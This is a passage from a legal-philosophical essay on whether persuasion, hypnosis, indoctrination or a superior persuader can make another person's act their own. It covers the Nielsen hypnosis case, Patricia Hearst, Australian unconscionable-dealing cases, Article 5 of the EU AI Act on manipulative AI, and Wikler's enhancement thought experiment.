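The Medico-Legal Council, which advises Danish courts on medical questions, was more cautious than Reiter. It declined to judge the evidence about what Nielsen had done, Herwitz (1962) reports in *Det menneskelige ansvar*, a book of essays on crime and responsibility. The council said that influence of the kind alleged could in principle have produced a mental abnormality like Hardrup's. But it found no grounds to think that Hardrup had committed the crimes under hypnosis in the proper sense, and no certain proof that he was following a command Nielsen had planted earlier.

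On 17 July 1954 a jury nevertheless found that Nielsen had instigated the crimes through various kinds of influence, "including hypnotic influences". The verdict covered the 1950 robbery, the attempted robbery in 1951 and both murders, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961). Nielsen received life imprisonment. Hardrup received psychopathic detention, an indefinite measure for offenders whose mental abnormality made an ordinary sentence seem unsuitable. The Supreme Court upheld both outcomes in November 1955.

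Hardrup was therefore not an innocent agent. The court didn't need a theory of hypnosis to convict Nielsen, because section 23 of the Danish code makes anyone who incites an offence liable for it. In an essay written before the trial, Herwitz predicted that judges would avoid the subject of hypnosis wherever they could. Proof of strong influence is enough to convict the inciter, whether or not the influence was hypnotic. A person who acted under hypnotic compulsion wouldn't be responsible, but if he was also mentally ill, Herwitz expected judges to rely on the illness as the safer ground.

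Some time after the Supreme Court's decision, Hardrup withdrew what he had said about hypnosis, and Denmark's Special Court of Revision had to decide whether to order a new trial. The prosecutors said they had never claimed that Hardrup was hypnotised during the robbery. They argued that Nielsen had influenced him by suggestion, with hypnosis as an aid, and that this was incitement in any event. The court rejected the hypnosis theory because there was little direct evidence for it apart from Hardrup's own statements. But it refused a new trial because it found that the jury hadn't misjudged the remaining evidence against Nielsen. Herwitz considers this explanation far too short, which seems right, since the jury had named hypnosis in its verdict.

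Nielsen also complained to the European human rights institutions in Strasbourg. In 1961 the Committee of Ministers decided that Denmark had not violated his right to a fair trial, but it did not decide whether Reiter was right about hypnosis. Nielsen and Hardrup both left custody in 1967.

### Nielsen's power or Hardrup's illness?

Nielsen's conviction depended on what he had done to Hardrup, while Hardrup's detention depended on his own abnormal condition. The council thought it possible that Nielsen had caused that condition, but the court could detain Hardrup without deciding whether he had. A man with the same abnormality who had never met Nielsen might have been sent to the same institution.

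Orne thought Reiter had greatly exaggerated Nielsen's power. Reiter had hardly met Nielsen, and took most of the story from what Hardrup said under hypnosis. He trusted it partly because he had given Hardrup the suggestion that he couldn't lie, but people can resist such suggestions. Nielsen had supposedly also "locked" Hardrup so that nobody else could hypnotise him, but Reiter was able to.

Orne preferred to explain the crimes by the relationship between the two men, which he described as a shared psychotic system. He knew of only three documented cases in 25 years in which hypnosis had played a part in a real crime, and in all three the hypnotist and the subject had an intense relationship before the hypnosis began. In Orne's account, hypnosis allowed Hardrup to hide his motives from himself and disclaim responsibility for things he could have done without it.

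About forty prisoners and guards from Horsens gave statements suggesting that Nielsen already controlled Hardrup there, so the claim that Nielsen dominated him didn't rest on Hardrup's word alone. But Hardrup also had aims of his own. Strand points out in Lindblad's podcast that Hardrup had served in the auxiliary police that the Germans set up in Denmark, one of the most hated organisations of the occupation, and had been in gunfights. Strand thinks Hardrup spent his life looking for a cause, found Nazism and then the new party, and robbed the bank because the party needed money.

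One detail in Orne's review is awkward for the relative view. By Reiter's own account, Nielsen was of low average intelligence and Hardrup was highly intelligent. If Nielsen did control Hardrup, he controlled a man more capable than himself, at least in general reasoning. Nielsen may have been good at reading Hardrup in particular. But their years together, Hardrup's despair and his belief in X are enough to explain the influence without Nielsen being the cleverer man.

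### Why duress did not fit Patricia Hearst

On 4 February 1974 the Symbionese Liberation Army, a tiny armed revolutionary group, kidnapped Patricia Hearst from her flat in Berkeley, California. She was a 19-year-old student and a granddaughter of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. By her account, her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, threatened to kill her, lectured her on their politics and raped her. In early April they released a recording in which she said she had chosen to stay and fight with them. Twelve days later, security cameras filmed her holding a carbine while the group robbed a bank.

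In May she was alone in a van outside a Los Angeles sports shop when the staff tried to detain two of her companions. She fired at the shop and they got away. The FBI didn't arrest her until September 1975.

At her trial in 1976 the defence called three psychiatrists, Louis Jolyon West, Robert Jay Lifton and Orne. West and Lifton had studied prisoners whose Chinese captors used isolation, exhaustion, fear and dependence to extract confessions and change beliefs during and after the Korean War. Researchers call this coercive persuasion, and the newspapers called it brainwashing. Orne examined whether Hearst was faking and testified that she wasn't. Two doctors for the prosecution, Joel Fort and Harry Kozol, replied that she had been unhappy and rebellious before the kidnapping and had joined the group willingly.

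The jury convicted Hearst of armed bank robbery and a firearms offence, and she was sentenced to seven years. President Carter commuted the sentence in 1979, after she had served nearly two years, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001. The official reason for the commutation was that she would never have taken part in the crimes but for what her captors had done to her. That sounds very much like an excuse, but Carter was exercising mercy, and neither the commutation nor the pardon overturned the verdict.

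Hearst's lawyers relied on duress, the form of compulsion that American law recognises. Courts usually allow it only if the defendant acted because of an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable chance to escape. If Hearst held the carbine because the other robbers would otherwise have shot her, she met that test. But if they had changed her so thoroughly that she wanted to rob the bank, the threat was no longer her reason for robbing it. Evidence of a real conversion therefore undermined the duress defence it was supposed to support.

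Hearst could have driven away instead of firing at the shop in Los Angeles, so it was hard to believe that anyone was forcing her at that moment. A sincere convert might have done just what she did. The defense could still argue that fear had become so habitual that she no longer saw a chance to leave, which is a reasonable claim about someone who had spent weeks in a closet. But this argument keeps the case within duress only by denying that she had really adopted the group's aims.

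The Model Penal Code is a little broader, covering someone coerced by force as well as by threats of force, if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Past violence might therefore count. But "coerced" still most naturally describes someone who would rather not commit the crime. The insanity defense doesn't fit a convert either, if she understands what she is doing and can control herself.

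### Can a guilty mind belong to someone else?

In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978), the American law professor Richard Delgado proposed a separate defence for people like Hearst. He accepted that such a defendant may have the mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the offence requires, but argued that it may not be her own because her captors implanted it.

Delgado's argument goes a step beyond innocent agency. In *R v Michael*, the five-year-old had no guilty mind, so the court only had to attribute his act to Catherine Michael, who did. Delgado's defendant has a guilty mind as well, and Delgado wants the law to attribute that to someone else too.

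The defence would be open only to a defendant who had gone through thought reform and taken on the criminal intention of the people who subjected her to it. Delgado offers criteria for deciding when intention has been transferred in this way. Relevant evidence would presumably include how the captors treated her, how sharply her new aims departed from her old ones, whose interests the crime served, and whether she gave up those aims once she was free. Hearst would have a strong case on all of these points. Hardrup's case would be weaker, because Nielsen was his fellow prisoner, not his jailer, and because Hardrup had been drawn to mystical nationalism before they met.

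Joshua Dressler, a criminal law scholar, replied in the same journal in 1979, and the subtitle of his article, *Courting a Determinist Legal System*, gives his main objection. A convert reasons, chooses and acts on her values, and criminal courts don't normally ask where a person's values came from. Someone who grows up among thieves didn't choose his upbringing, and it may have shaped him more deeply than a few months of captivity could. If the law excuses Hearst because other people caused her to have criminal aims, it is difficult to see why it should punish him. Applied consistently, the argument would excuse everyone, because everyone's character has causes outside their control.

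Richard Delgado answered with *A Response to Professor Dressler*. His original proposal already suggests a reply to the objection, because it relied on particular people having deliberately given Hearst their own criminal purpose, not just on her aims having causes. Nobody usually does that to the thief's son, and his upbringing did not displace values he already held as an adult. Excusing Hearst could also fit an ordinary view of blame, on which an offence matters partly because of what it reveals about the offender's character. A crime committed a few weeks after such treatment reveals rather little about hers.

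That narrows the defence but doesn't fully remove the difficulty. A recruiter who brings a contented accountant into a terrorist cell has also deliberately given an adult new criminal aims, and few people would acquit the accountant. Hearst, unlike him, was shut in a closet, threatened and raped. Her defence therefore seems to rest mainly on the wrongful means used against her, and a persuader who changed someone's values by argument alone would not have used any.

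A requirement that the defendant drop the new aims once she is free would raise another problem. Hearst renounced the group after her arrest. If her captors had indoctrinated her more effectively and she had gone on believing, she would have lost an important piece of evidence for her defence because the indoctrination had worked. And if her new beliefs had lasted for thirty years, it would have become increasingly strange to call them someone else's.

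American courts have not adopted Delgado's proposal. In 1990 Steven Fishman, who was charged with fraud, tried to introduce expert evidence that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The judge excluded it, partly because scientists didn't generally accept that religious groups could do this without physical force. In 2003 lawyers for Lee Boyd Malvo, who was 17 when he took part in the sniper killings around Washington, supported an insanity defence with evidence that his much older companion had indoctrinated him. The jury convicted him but spared him the death penalty. As with Hearst, evidence of indoctrination seems to have helped him get a lighter punishment, but not an acquittal.

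### What hypnosis and indoctrination can do

All this assumes that a person can implant a purpose in somebody who would otherwise reject it. Wójcik (2025) reports in *Hypnosis as a means of committing a crime* that most scholars think a hypnotist can't make people act against their own ethics. She disagrees, but the experiments she relies on are old and weak. In one, a hypnotist handed a man a piece of chalk, called it a knife and had him stab an imaginary beggar. In another, people watched nitric acid dissolve a coin and then, under hypnosis, threw what they took to be the acid at an assistant. The experimenters had arranged to replace it with coloured water, but once the assistant forgot to make the swap.

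Orne had explained in his 1960 review why such experiments prove little. Volunteers know they are dealing with a reputable scientist and assume he won't let anyone get hurt. Orne and a colleague later repeated the acid experiment and found that people who weren't hypnotized would throw the acid too. The original result was real, but it wasn't evidence that hypnosis has any special power. A convincing experiment would need a hypnotist who appeared to want a real crime for his own profit, and no responsible researcher could take such an experiment very far.

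Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, points out that the dispute is also badly framed. Believers can say that anyone who refuses wasn't hypnotized deeply enough, and sceptics can say that anyone who obeys was willing all along.

Wójcik takes a better argument from the psychologist Hans Eysenck. A hypnotist may be unable to override a person's values but able to change what the person thinks is happening. One hypnotist told a soldier that a Japanese enemy was about to kill him, and the soldier began to choke his own commander. Wójcik also describes a Kansas case from the 1890s in which a farmer, Anderson Gray, supposedly hypnotised a labourer into shooting a witness. The labourer went free because he believed his life was in danger, and a court convicted Gray of murder. If hypnosis works like this, the law hardly needs a special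 category for it, because a person with a false belief about the facts can already be an innocent agent.

The real cases mostly point to relationships as the source of influence. Herwitz regards the Heidelberg trial of the 1930s as the best documented. A man named Walter had allegedly hypnotised a woman for years, abused her sexually and got her to make several attempts on her husband's life. A critic objected in 1938 that an intense love affair could explain her behaviour just as well, and that hypnosis gave her a convenient way to avoid blame. *Sexual abuse and the abuse of hypnosis in the therapeutic relationship*, an expert witness's account of a lay hypnotist accused of abusing nine women, reports that hypnosis strengthened some of the women's feeling that they weren't acting voluntarily, but that the coercion became possible only once the man had persuaded them to see him as their therapist.

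Herwitz thinks that nobody can ordinarily hypnotise a normal person into murder, but that years of conditioning might wear down a person's inhibitions, especially if the crime comes to serve an ideal they already hold. He adds that something similar can happen in sexual dependence without hypnosis.

Intensive indoctrination has had modest success too. Of the thousands of American soldiers who survived captivity in Korea, 21 refused to go home. In the late 1970s the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church in Britain, a group that newspapers regularly accused of brainwashing. Roughly nine in ten didn't join. These figures are evidence against a technique that works on anybody, but they don't show that the few who converted did so freely.

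Psychiatrists accept that prolonged coercion can damage a person's sense of who they are. Since 2013 the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, has listed an identity disturbance due to "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion" among the dissociative disorders, citing captivity, torture and recruitment by cults as possible causes. The entry would have helped Hearst's experts. But a defendant who relied on it would be claiming a disorder, and a court could excuse her for her mental state without comparing her abilities with those of the people who coerced her.

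## Gifts, gambling and the EU AI Act: weakness judged against the stronger party

Judges deciding whether to undo a gift or contract often have to compare the two people involved, which the courts that tried Hardrup and Hearst didn't need to do. In Australia, as in England, these cases fall under equity, a body of rules that lets judges order a benefit returned when keeping it would offend good conscience, even if the giver signed the required papers.

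Equity has two doctrines for this. Under undue influence, judges set a transaction aside because one person had so much sway over the other that the other didn't consent independently. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, they have traditionally presumed the influence, and the solicitor has had to show that the client acted freely, for example by proving that the client took independent advice. Unconscionable dealing covers taking unfair advantage of another person's weakness. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), the High Court of Australia repeated an earlier judge's explanation that undue influence concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the stronger party's conduct.

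The two can overlap. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a man told his fiancée, who had moved to Australia to marry him, that there would be no wedding unless she signed a property agreement. She had no job, no visa of her own and no home to go back to. The trial judge found that he held "every bargaining chip and every power" (quoted on Australian Contract Law, a website of case summaries). The High Court found both undue influence and a special disadvantage that he had partly created.

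Undue influence is relational by definition, since a person can only be under the influence of someone else. But the influence needn't come from superior ability. Thorne's own solicitor had told her not to sign the agreement. That advice might have made up for a gap in ability, but it didn't help her, because she already understood that the agreement was bad and felt she had no choice.

### What counts as a special disadvantage

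The High Court stated the modern rule on unconscionable dealing in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Judges can intervene when some condition or circumstance puts one party "at a special disadvantage vis-à-vis another" and the other takes unfair advantage of it. The disadvantage must seriously affect the weaker party's ability to judge his own interests. An earlier judge had given poverty, sickness, age, drunkenness, illiteracy and a lack of necessary explanation as examples. He thought these mattered because they put one party at a serious disadvantage compared with the other, though most of them look like the fixed conditions that a defender of the threshold view would list.

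The stronger party must also know about the weakness, though courts disagree about what counts as knowing. In *Amadio*, Justice Mason wrote that it was enough if the stronger party "ought to know". In 2013 the High Court read this as covering only people who know or who deliberately shut their eyes, and required "a predatory state of mind". Later decisions returned to the older wording without overruling the 2013 decision. *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, by Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, describes the resulting confusion in the lower courts and proposes extending the doctrine to a stronger party who knows of the weakness and carelessly fails to do anything about it.

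The usual remedy is rescission, which undoes the transaction completely or on conditions. An Australian court can order it even if the terms were fair, although very bad terms can be evidence that someone exploited a weakness. A court could therefore enforce a sale against one buyer but undo the same sale, at the same price, for another.

Bigwood and colleagues describe the weaker party's vulnerability in terms of asymmetries in power, opportunity or ability between the two people. Ability is on that list, so a capability gap could count in principle. But they add that inequality alone, even when very serious, is no ground for relief, and that people are generally entitled to the benefit of their own negotiating skill. Australian Contract Law's *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* summarises a case in which a couple needed to sell their business, largely because their daughter was ill, and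 the owners of the premises knew this when bargaining with them. The High Court held by four to one that the couple had merely lacked bargaining power.

### The solicitor who gave away a house

Louis Diprose was a practising solicitor whose second marriage was ending when he met Carol Louth at a party in Tasmania in 1981. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* recounts that he fell in love with her, and she made it clear that she didn't feel the same way. They slept together twice in about seven years. She turned down his proposal and moved to Adelaide. He followed her, although she had told him she had met another man. He wrote her poems, bought her a television and a washing machine, and paid household bills he found lying around.

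Louth rented her house cheaply from her sister's husband. When that marriage broke up in 1984, he suggested she put her name on a housing list, since she couldn't assume she would live there for ever. She told Diprose that the house would have to be sold and that she would kill herself if she had to leave. In May 1985 Diprose bought it for $58,000 and, because she insisted, put it in her name. Three years later they quarrelled. He asked her to transfer the house to him, she refused, and he sued.

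The trial judge found that Diprose was emotionally dependent on Louth, that this was obvious to her, and that she had "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis". He ruled that the house belonged to Diprose in equity, and the High Court upheld the ruling six to one in 1992. Chief Justice Mason thought only such dependence could explain why Diprose had entirely disregarded his own interests. Justice Brennan thought the relationship differed so much in degree from an ordinary courtship that it differed in kind.

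Justice Toohey dissented. He pointed out that Diprose was a solicitor and must have known what it meant to put a house in someone else's name. Buying the house had been Diprose's own idea, and he had taken plenty of time over it. Louth had never pretended to love him. Toohey also doubted that the evidence supported the finding of a manufactured crisis.

Toohey was surely right that Diprose understood the transaction, but the majority didn't rely on any misunderstanding. They thought he couldn't weigh his own interests when Louth's safety seemed to be at stake. He could presumably have advised a client against the same gift. If the brother-in-law had asked him for a free house, he would have refused, and any court would have treated him as capable of deciding. So the judgment of his capacity depends on who the other party is, as the relative view holds.

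However, Louth's advantages over Diprose were his love for her and her knowledge that nobody was about to evict her, not a greater ability to reason. The judges weighed these two advantages differently. Grossi (2018), in *Love as a Disadvantage in Law*, reads the decision as treating love itself as the special disadvantage. That fits the passages about dependence, but Justice Deane said expressly that the disadvantage was more than infatuation. He included Diprose's extreme vulnerability in a false crisis that Louth had largely created. On his reasoning, a woman who honestly accepted a house from an infatuated man might well have kept it.

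### The gambler who lost $20.5 million

The trial judge accepted that Harry Kakavas also had a weakness. In 1994 he lost $110,000 of his father's money at Crown's casino in Melbourne and defrauded a finance company of about $286,000. He excluded himself from the casino in 1995, and a psychologist diagnosed him as a pathological gambler in 1996. When the exclusion order ended in 1998, Crown banned him because he was facing armed robbery charges.

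In late 2004 Crown learned that he was gambling large sums in Las Vegas and contacted him. It offered to lift the ban if a psychologist or psychiatrist confirmed that he no longer had a gambling problem. When the psychologist who had treated him refused, a Crown officer urged him to "try any psychologist". Another psychologist wrote that she couldn't assess whether he should be readmitted, but passed on his statement that he had conquered his past demons. Crown let him back in, offering inducements that included rebates on his losses and trips on its private jet. Between June 2005 and August 2006 he bet a total of $1.479 billion at baccarat and lost $20.5 million.

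Kakavas first argued that Crown had lured him in. When that failed, he told the High Court that Crown had exploited his inability to make worthwhile decisions while he was at the table. All seven judges rejected this.

The High Court relied partly on the trial judge's view of the medical evidence. A clinical psychologist called by Kakavas had testified that inducements would make it "virtually impossible" for him to resist gambling. A psychiatrist called by the casino agreed that he was a pathological gambler but thought such people can still choose to stop, as they do when they leave with money in their accounts. The trial judge accepted the diagnosis but not the loss of control, because Kakavas had several times resisted the urge to place another bet. The High Court added that each time he decided to go to the casino, he was away from the tables and not overcome by excitement.

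The judges also weren't satisfied that Crown knew of any inability on Kakavas's part to look after his own interests. He seemed to be a rich and confident businessman, and the trial judge called him "a natural salesman and negotiator". This view is rather generous to Crown, which knew that psychologists had treated him and that one of them wouldn't clear him. The judges explained Crown's request for a report as a precaution against being sued. But Kakavas had tried hard to persuade Crown that he had overcome his problem.

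Finally, the casino's aim was open. The High Court of Australia observed that each side in a bet openly tries to take the other's money, so it would be odd to call the loser of an honest game a victim. For the same reason, a beginner who loses to a grandmaster has no grounds for complaint.

### Why only one of them was specially disadvantaged

Deception and knowledge would be enough to explain the different results. Louth lied about the house and knew how dependent Diprose was, while Crown ran an honest game and, on the court's findings, didn't know that Kakavas couldn't protect himself, if that was true.

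Another difference matters more for the relative view. Diprose's weakness was specific to Louth, whereas Kakavas would have had the same urge to gamble, and the same ability to decide, in any casino. After his last visit to Crown he lost money in Las Vegas, the Bahamas and New Zealand. The trial judge said he had already chosen to gamble and "the only remaining choice was where". The High Court approved a lower judge's statement that the disadvantage must exist in dealing with the particular other party, and that Crown had no greater advantage over Kakavas than over any other gambler.

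That last remark is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the doctrine to a vastly superior persuader. If an AI system could out-argue every adult on earth by about the same margin, nobody's disadvantage would be special in the lower judge's sense. A defender of the relative view can reply that the rule in *Amadio* compares the two parties with each other, not the weaker party with the rest of the public. The reply has some force, because the judge was discussing standard bets with odds that every gambler knows favour the house. But when the High Court gave examples of gamblers who could be victims, it mentioned people who were drunk, adolescent, senile or "simply incompetent". All of these people have abilities that are low by ordinary standards, and the list doesn't include ordinary adults who face a far more capable opponent.

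*Louth* is therefore a better precedent than *Kakavas* for the relative view, but it supports that view only where the weaker party is attached to and dependent on the stronger. Applying the doctrine to a persuader without such a hold on its listener would depend on the word "ability" in the academic account, and neither case tests how broadly that word can be read.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

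Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. Point (a) protects everyone. It applies when a system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on another person, so the ban could cover a system that manipulates an adult into hurting someone else.

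Under this wording, a person with no disorder can lose some of their ability to decide because of how a machine treats them. But it compares the person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique, not the person's abilities with the machine's. So the provider of even a modest chatbot breaks the rule if the chatbot uses a forbidden technique with the required effect, while the provider of a brilliant one that argues openly and truthfully probably doesn't, however many people it convinces. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which aren't binding on courts, treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban.

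The uncertain cases are those in which a machine uses its superior ability to work out which true statements, in which order, will move a particular listener. Each statement alone would pass as ordinary persuasion, but the plan as a whole might count as manipulative. If courts took that view, the capability gap would matter as the means of manipulation, but its size would still not be the test.

The EU ban on manipulative techniques does not require a predatory state of mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it applies even where there is no intention to manipulate. That reading is in tension with the word "purposefully" in the article, but the article also covers systems that merely have a distorting effect. Not requiring intention also avoids a difficulty with the Australian doctrine, under which a court would have to decide what an AI company,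 or the system itself, knew about one user's weakness.

Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" where the aim or effect is to distort their behaviour and significant harm is likely. It doesn't require any particular technique, or proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but it covers only the listed vulnerabilities. That limit makes it closer to the Californian list of people who can be innocent agents than to the open-ended Australian doctrine.

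If a machine had played Louth's part, Diprose would have had trouble relying on point (b), because he was neither disabled nor poor and infatuation isn't on the list. He would have needed point (a), where the lie about the house could count as a deceptive technique. Kakavas might have had a better chance than Diprose under point (b), if a court accepted pathological gambling as a disability. Neither man could have relied on being less intelligent than the system. Lawmakers would probably not have listed specific vulnerabilities if they had thought that every human being is vulnerable to AI in the relevant sense.

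Both provisions remain in force. An amending regulation published in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a larger role in enforcement. A company that supplies or uses a system in breach of Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 does not settle whether a person whom the system manipulated into a crime is guilty of it.

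### From undoing a gift to excusing a crime

*Louth* does answer one objection to the relative view, that courts couldn't work with an incapacity that exists only towards one other person. Australian judges do so without having to declare the weaker party incompetent in general, though they don't find it easy. Toohey and a judge in the court below both sided with Louth, and Bigwood and colleagues note that trial and appeal judges often disagree about whether the same facts amount to a special disadvantage.

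The judges in *Louth* held that Louth couldn't fairly keep what Diprose had given her. To treat him as an innocent agent, a criminal court would have to go further than that and hold that she had bought the house herself, using him as her instrument. Rescission makes sense only because the gift was his and he is the one who should get the property back. Bigwood and colleagues say that an exploiter uses the other person "merely instrumentally" for gain, which sounds like innocent agency, but they are describing a wrong done to that person and don't attribute that person's act to the exploiter.

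The effect on third parties also matters. A court that wrongly undoes a gift deprives the recipient of property that cost her nothing, while a court that wrongly treats a killer as an instrument acquits someone who knowingly killed a person outside the relationship. It is reasonable to make Louth bear the consequences of Diprose's devotion, since she had exploited it, but it would be much harder to justify making a stranger bear them. Field's hold over Farquhar was probably as strong as Louth's over Diprose, but English judges still treated Farquhar's drinking as his own act, even though he harmed nobody else.

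Kakavas himself committed a crime of this kind, although no persuader was behind it. When he was sentenced for defrauding the finance company, he said in mitigation that he had done it to support his gambling addiction, and he went to prison for four months. If Diprose had taken the $58,000 from a client's account, a judge might have treated his infatuation as a reason for a lighter sentence, but it would hardly have made the theft Louth's act instead of his.

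## Wikler's thought experiment: ordinary adults among the cognitively enhanced

Daniel Wikler, an American philosopher, compared whole classes of people, whereas the Australian judges who decided *Louth* and *Kakavas* compared individuals. In a 1979 article he asked what entitles other adults to make decisions for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Thirty years later he asked whether people with artificially enhanced minds would be entitled to treat ordinary adults the same way.

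### Why the gifted may not overrule the average

The obvious justification for sometimes overruling people with mild intellectual disabilities is that they are worse than most adults at judging what is good for them. By the same reasoning, very gifted people could overrule average people about money, marriage and medical treatment, since they may also be better judges of such things. Anyone who finds that absurd needs another justification for overruling people with disabilities.

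Wikler's answer was a threshold view. Cofnas (2020) explains in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* that Wikler accepted that intelligence varies continuously, but held that each task requires a minimum amount of it and that differences above or below that minimum don't matter. For example, a professor of literature is no better at catching a bus than anyone else who can read the timetable. People of normal intelligence can manage the tasks of modern life, so Wikler concluded that they are all equally equipped to run their own lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted this argument in 1986.

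Cofnas rejects it. He argues that many practical problems have the same form as questions in an intelligence test, so people within the normal range also differ in how well they can look after their own interests. He would sometimes allow the state to coerce less intelligent people to stop them from harming themselves.

Wikler could accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion. The average driver presumably has more accidents than the best one, but that is no reason to take away the average driver's licence. Cofnas's argument is stronger for tasks that have no natural pass mark. A person either catches a bus or misses it, but almost any choice of pension could be a little better, and somebody has to decide how bad a choice must be before others may step in.

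The treatment of children raises the same difficulty. Schrag, in *The Child in the Moral Order*, imagines an explorer who discovers a society with two classes, the Tluda and the Dlihc. The Tluda are on average stronger, cleverer and better informed than the Dlihc, whom they feed and protect. The names are "adult" and "child" spelled backwards, but the description would fit Wikler's enhanced and ordinary people just as well. Godwin (2020), in *Children’s Capacities and Paternalism*, asks why adults may stop a child from making a harmful choice but may not stop another adult from making a choice with the same consequences. A defender of the threshold view has to name something that adults have and children lack, not just something that adults have more of.

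### A threshold that rises

The threshold protects ordinary adults only while they are above it, and its level depends on how hard the tasks are. Wikler compares a modern city with a farm. A man with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on the farm but badly in the city, although his abilities are the same. People of average ability built the city, with its banks, leases and tax forms, at a level of difficulty that suits them.

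In his later chapter, "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", Wikler supposes that enhancement produces a large population as far above today's normal adults as those adults are above people whom the law regards as mentally incompetent. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) outline the thought experiment in their introduction to *Human Enhancement Ethics*, which includes the chapter. At present, the law may stop incompetent adults from voting or making certain financial decisions, and may even restrict where they go. Wikler tentatively concludes that the enhanced population could impose similar restrictions on everyone else, and that in some circumstances they might even have a duty to.

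This doesn't commit Wikler to saying that cleverer people may rule simply because they are cleverer. Suppose the enhanced majority replaces the ordinary lease with one that suits them, a contract of ten thousand interacting clauses that each tenant must renegotiate every hour. An ordinary adult who tried to handle it alone would be homeless within a week, and would need a guardian by the same fixed standard the law applies now.

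Wikler considers whether ordinary adults could object to the change itself by claiming a natural right to live in a simple society. If they could, people with intellectual disabilities could presumably have claimed the same right against us, but we built a complex society anyway.

The comparison is weaker than it was in 1979, because fewer people now accept the treatment of disabled people it starts from. The UN's 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else's, and requires states to help them exercise it. Under that approach, an enhanced majority would have to provide ordinary adults with a competent adviser before it could consider appointing a guardian.

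In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) describes a political version of the same problem. Most people think that ordinary adults may set up democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand and that exclude children altogether. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might similarly be entitled to introduce institutions in which ordinary adults could play no useful part. If so, enhancing some people would harm others in an unusual way, by making it permissible to do more things to them. Douglas doesn't think that this or other possible harms clearly settle whether a state should allow enhancement, since cheaper goods and faster scientific progress could also benefit unenhanced people.

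Two such classes could arise without anyone planning it. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal state that makes safe genetic enhancement widely available, while many citizens refuse it because they distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Out of respect for their autonomy, the state doesn't force enhancement on them, but it may use persuasion and incentives. This reflects a common liberal assumption that persuading adults, unlike forcing them, doesn't violate their freedom. On the relative view, the assumption could fail if the persuading officials were enhanced and the citizens weren't.

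### Is being better at deciding ever enough?

In 2023 Gentzel answered Wikler with the "Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive 'Normals'". Gentzel argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't allow enhanced people to do the same to cognitively normal adults. That asymmetry makes sense if liberty depends on a person's ability to live by their own values, since ordinary adults don't lose that ability when other people become cleverer than they are.

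It helps less if the threshold for competence rises. If ordinary adults could no longer manage their affairs, the liberal rule about incompetent people would seem to cover them. To prevent this, a liberal would also have to limit how far the enhanced majority may complicate everyone else's life.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) gives a more exact condition for taking over someone's decisions. His main interest is epistocracy, a political system that gives more power to people who make better decisions. He starts with the "competence gap proviso", an exception to the right against paternalism. Under this proviso, interference is sometimes justified if a person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Despite the name, he doesn't think a gap in competence is enough to justify interference. If someone is already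 quite competent, another person may not take over merely because he is more competent.

In the notation used for the threshold and relative views, Estlund requires both $a < t$ and a persuader or guardian whose ability $p$ is sufficiently greater than $a$. The comparison between $p$ and $a$ protects people below the threshold. For example, a drunken father who would choose worse than his child is not entitled to overrule the child. A defender of the relative view instead uses the comparison to take some authority from people above the threshold.

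Estlund also counts interference to prevent moral mistakes as paternalism, and he assumes that people have less protection from interference when their acts affect others. This matters for crime because we don't need a theory of competence to justify stopping a woman who is about to poison a baby. Anyone may stop her, whether or not they are cleverer than she is.

In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) argues that setting a threshold for competence involves a hidden moral judgment. How well a patient can understand and weigh a decision is a factual matter of degree, but whether she does it well enough that her doctors must respect the result is a moral question. In practice, many doctors demand more ability when the patient's choice is riskier. Den Hartogh thinks they are weighing how harmful the choice would be, how much it matters by the patient's own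 values, how serious it would be to overrule her, and how well she can decide. He wants them to do so openly and to give up the single threshold.

Without a fixed line, there is more room to consider who has been influencing the patient. But den Hartogh doesn't list that person's ability among his considerations, and two of his other points count against adding it. He argues that authority to decide has to cover whatever the person chooses, so a patient who isn't competent to refuse an operation isn't competent to agree to it either. He also defends the usual presumption that adults are competent until there is a specific reason for doubt, because people can't otherwise treat each other as equals. That presumption would lapse in a great many conversations if talking to a cleverer person were enough to suspend it.

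### From "may I override you?" to "is your act mine?"

An ordinary adult whom an enhanced person talks into a murder isn't necessarily an innocent agent, even if Wikler is right that enhanced people may sometimes overrule ordinary adults.

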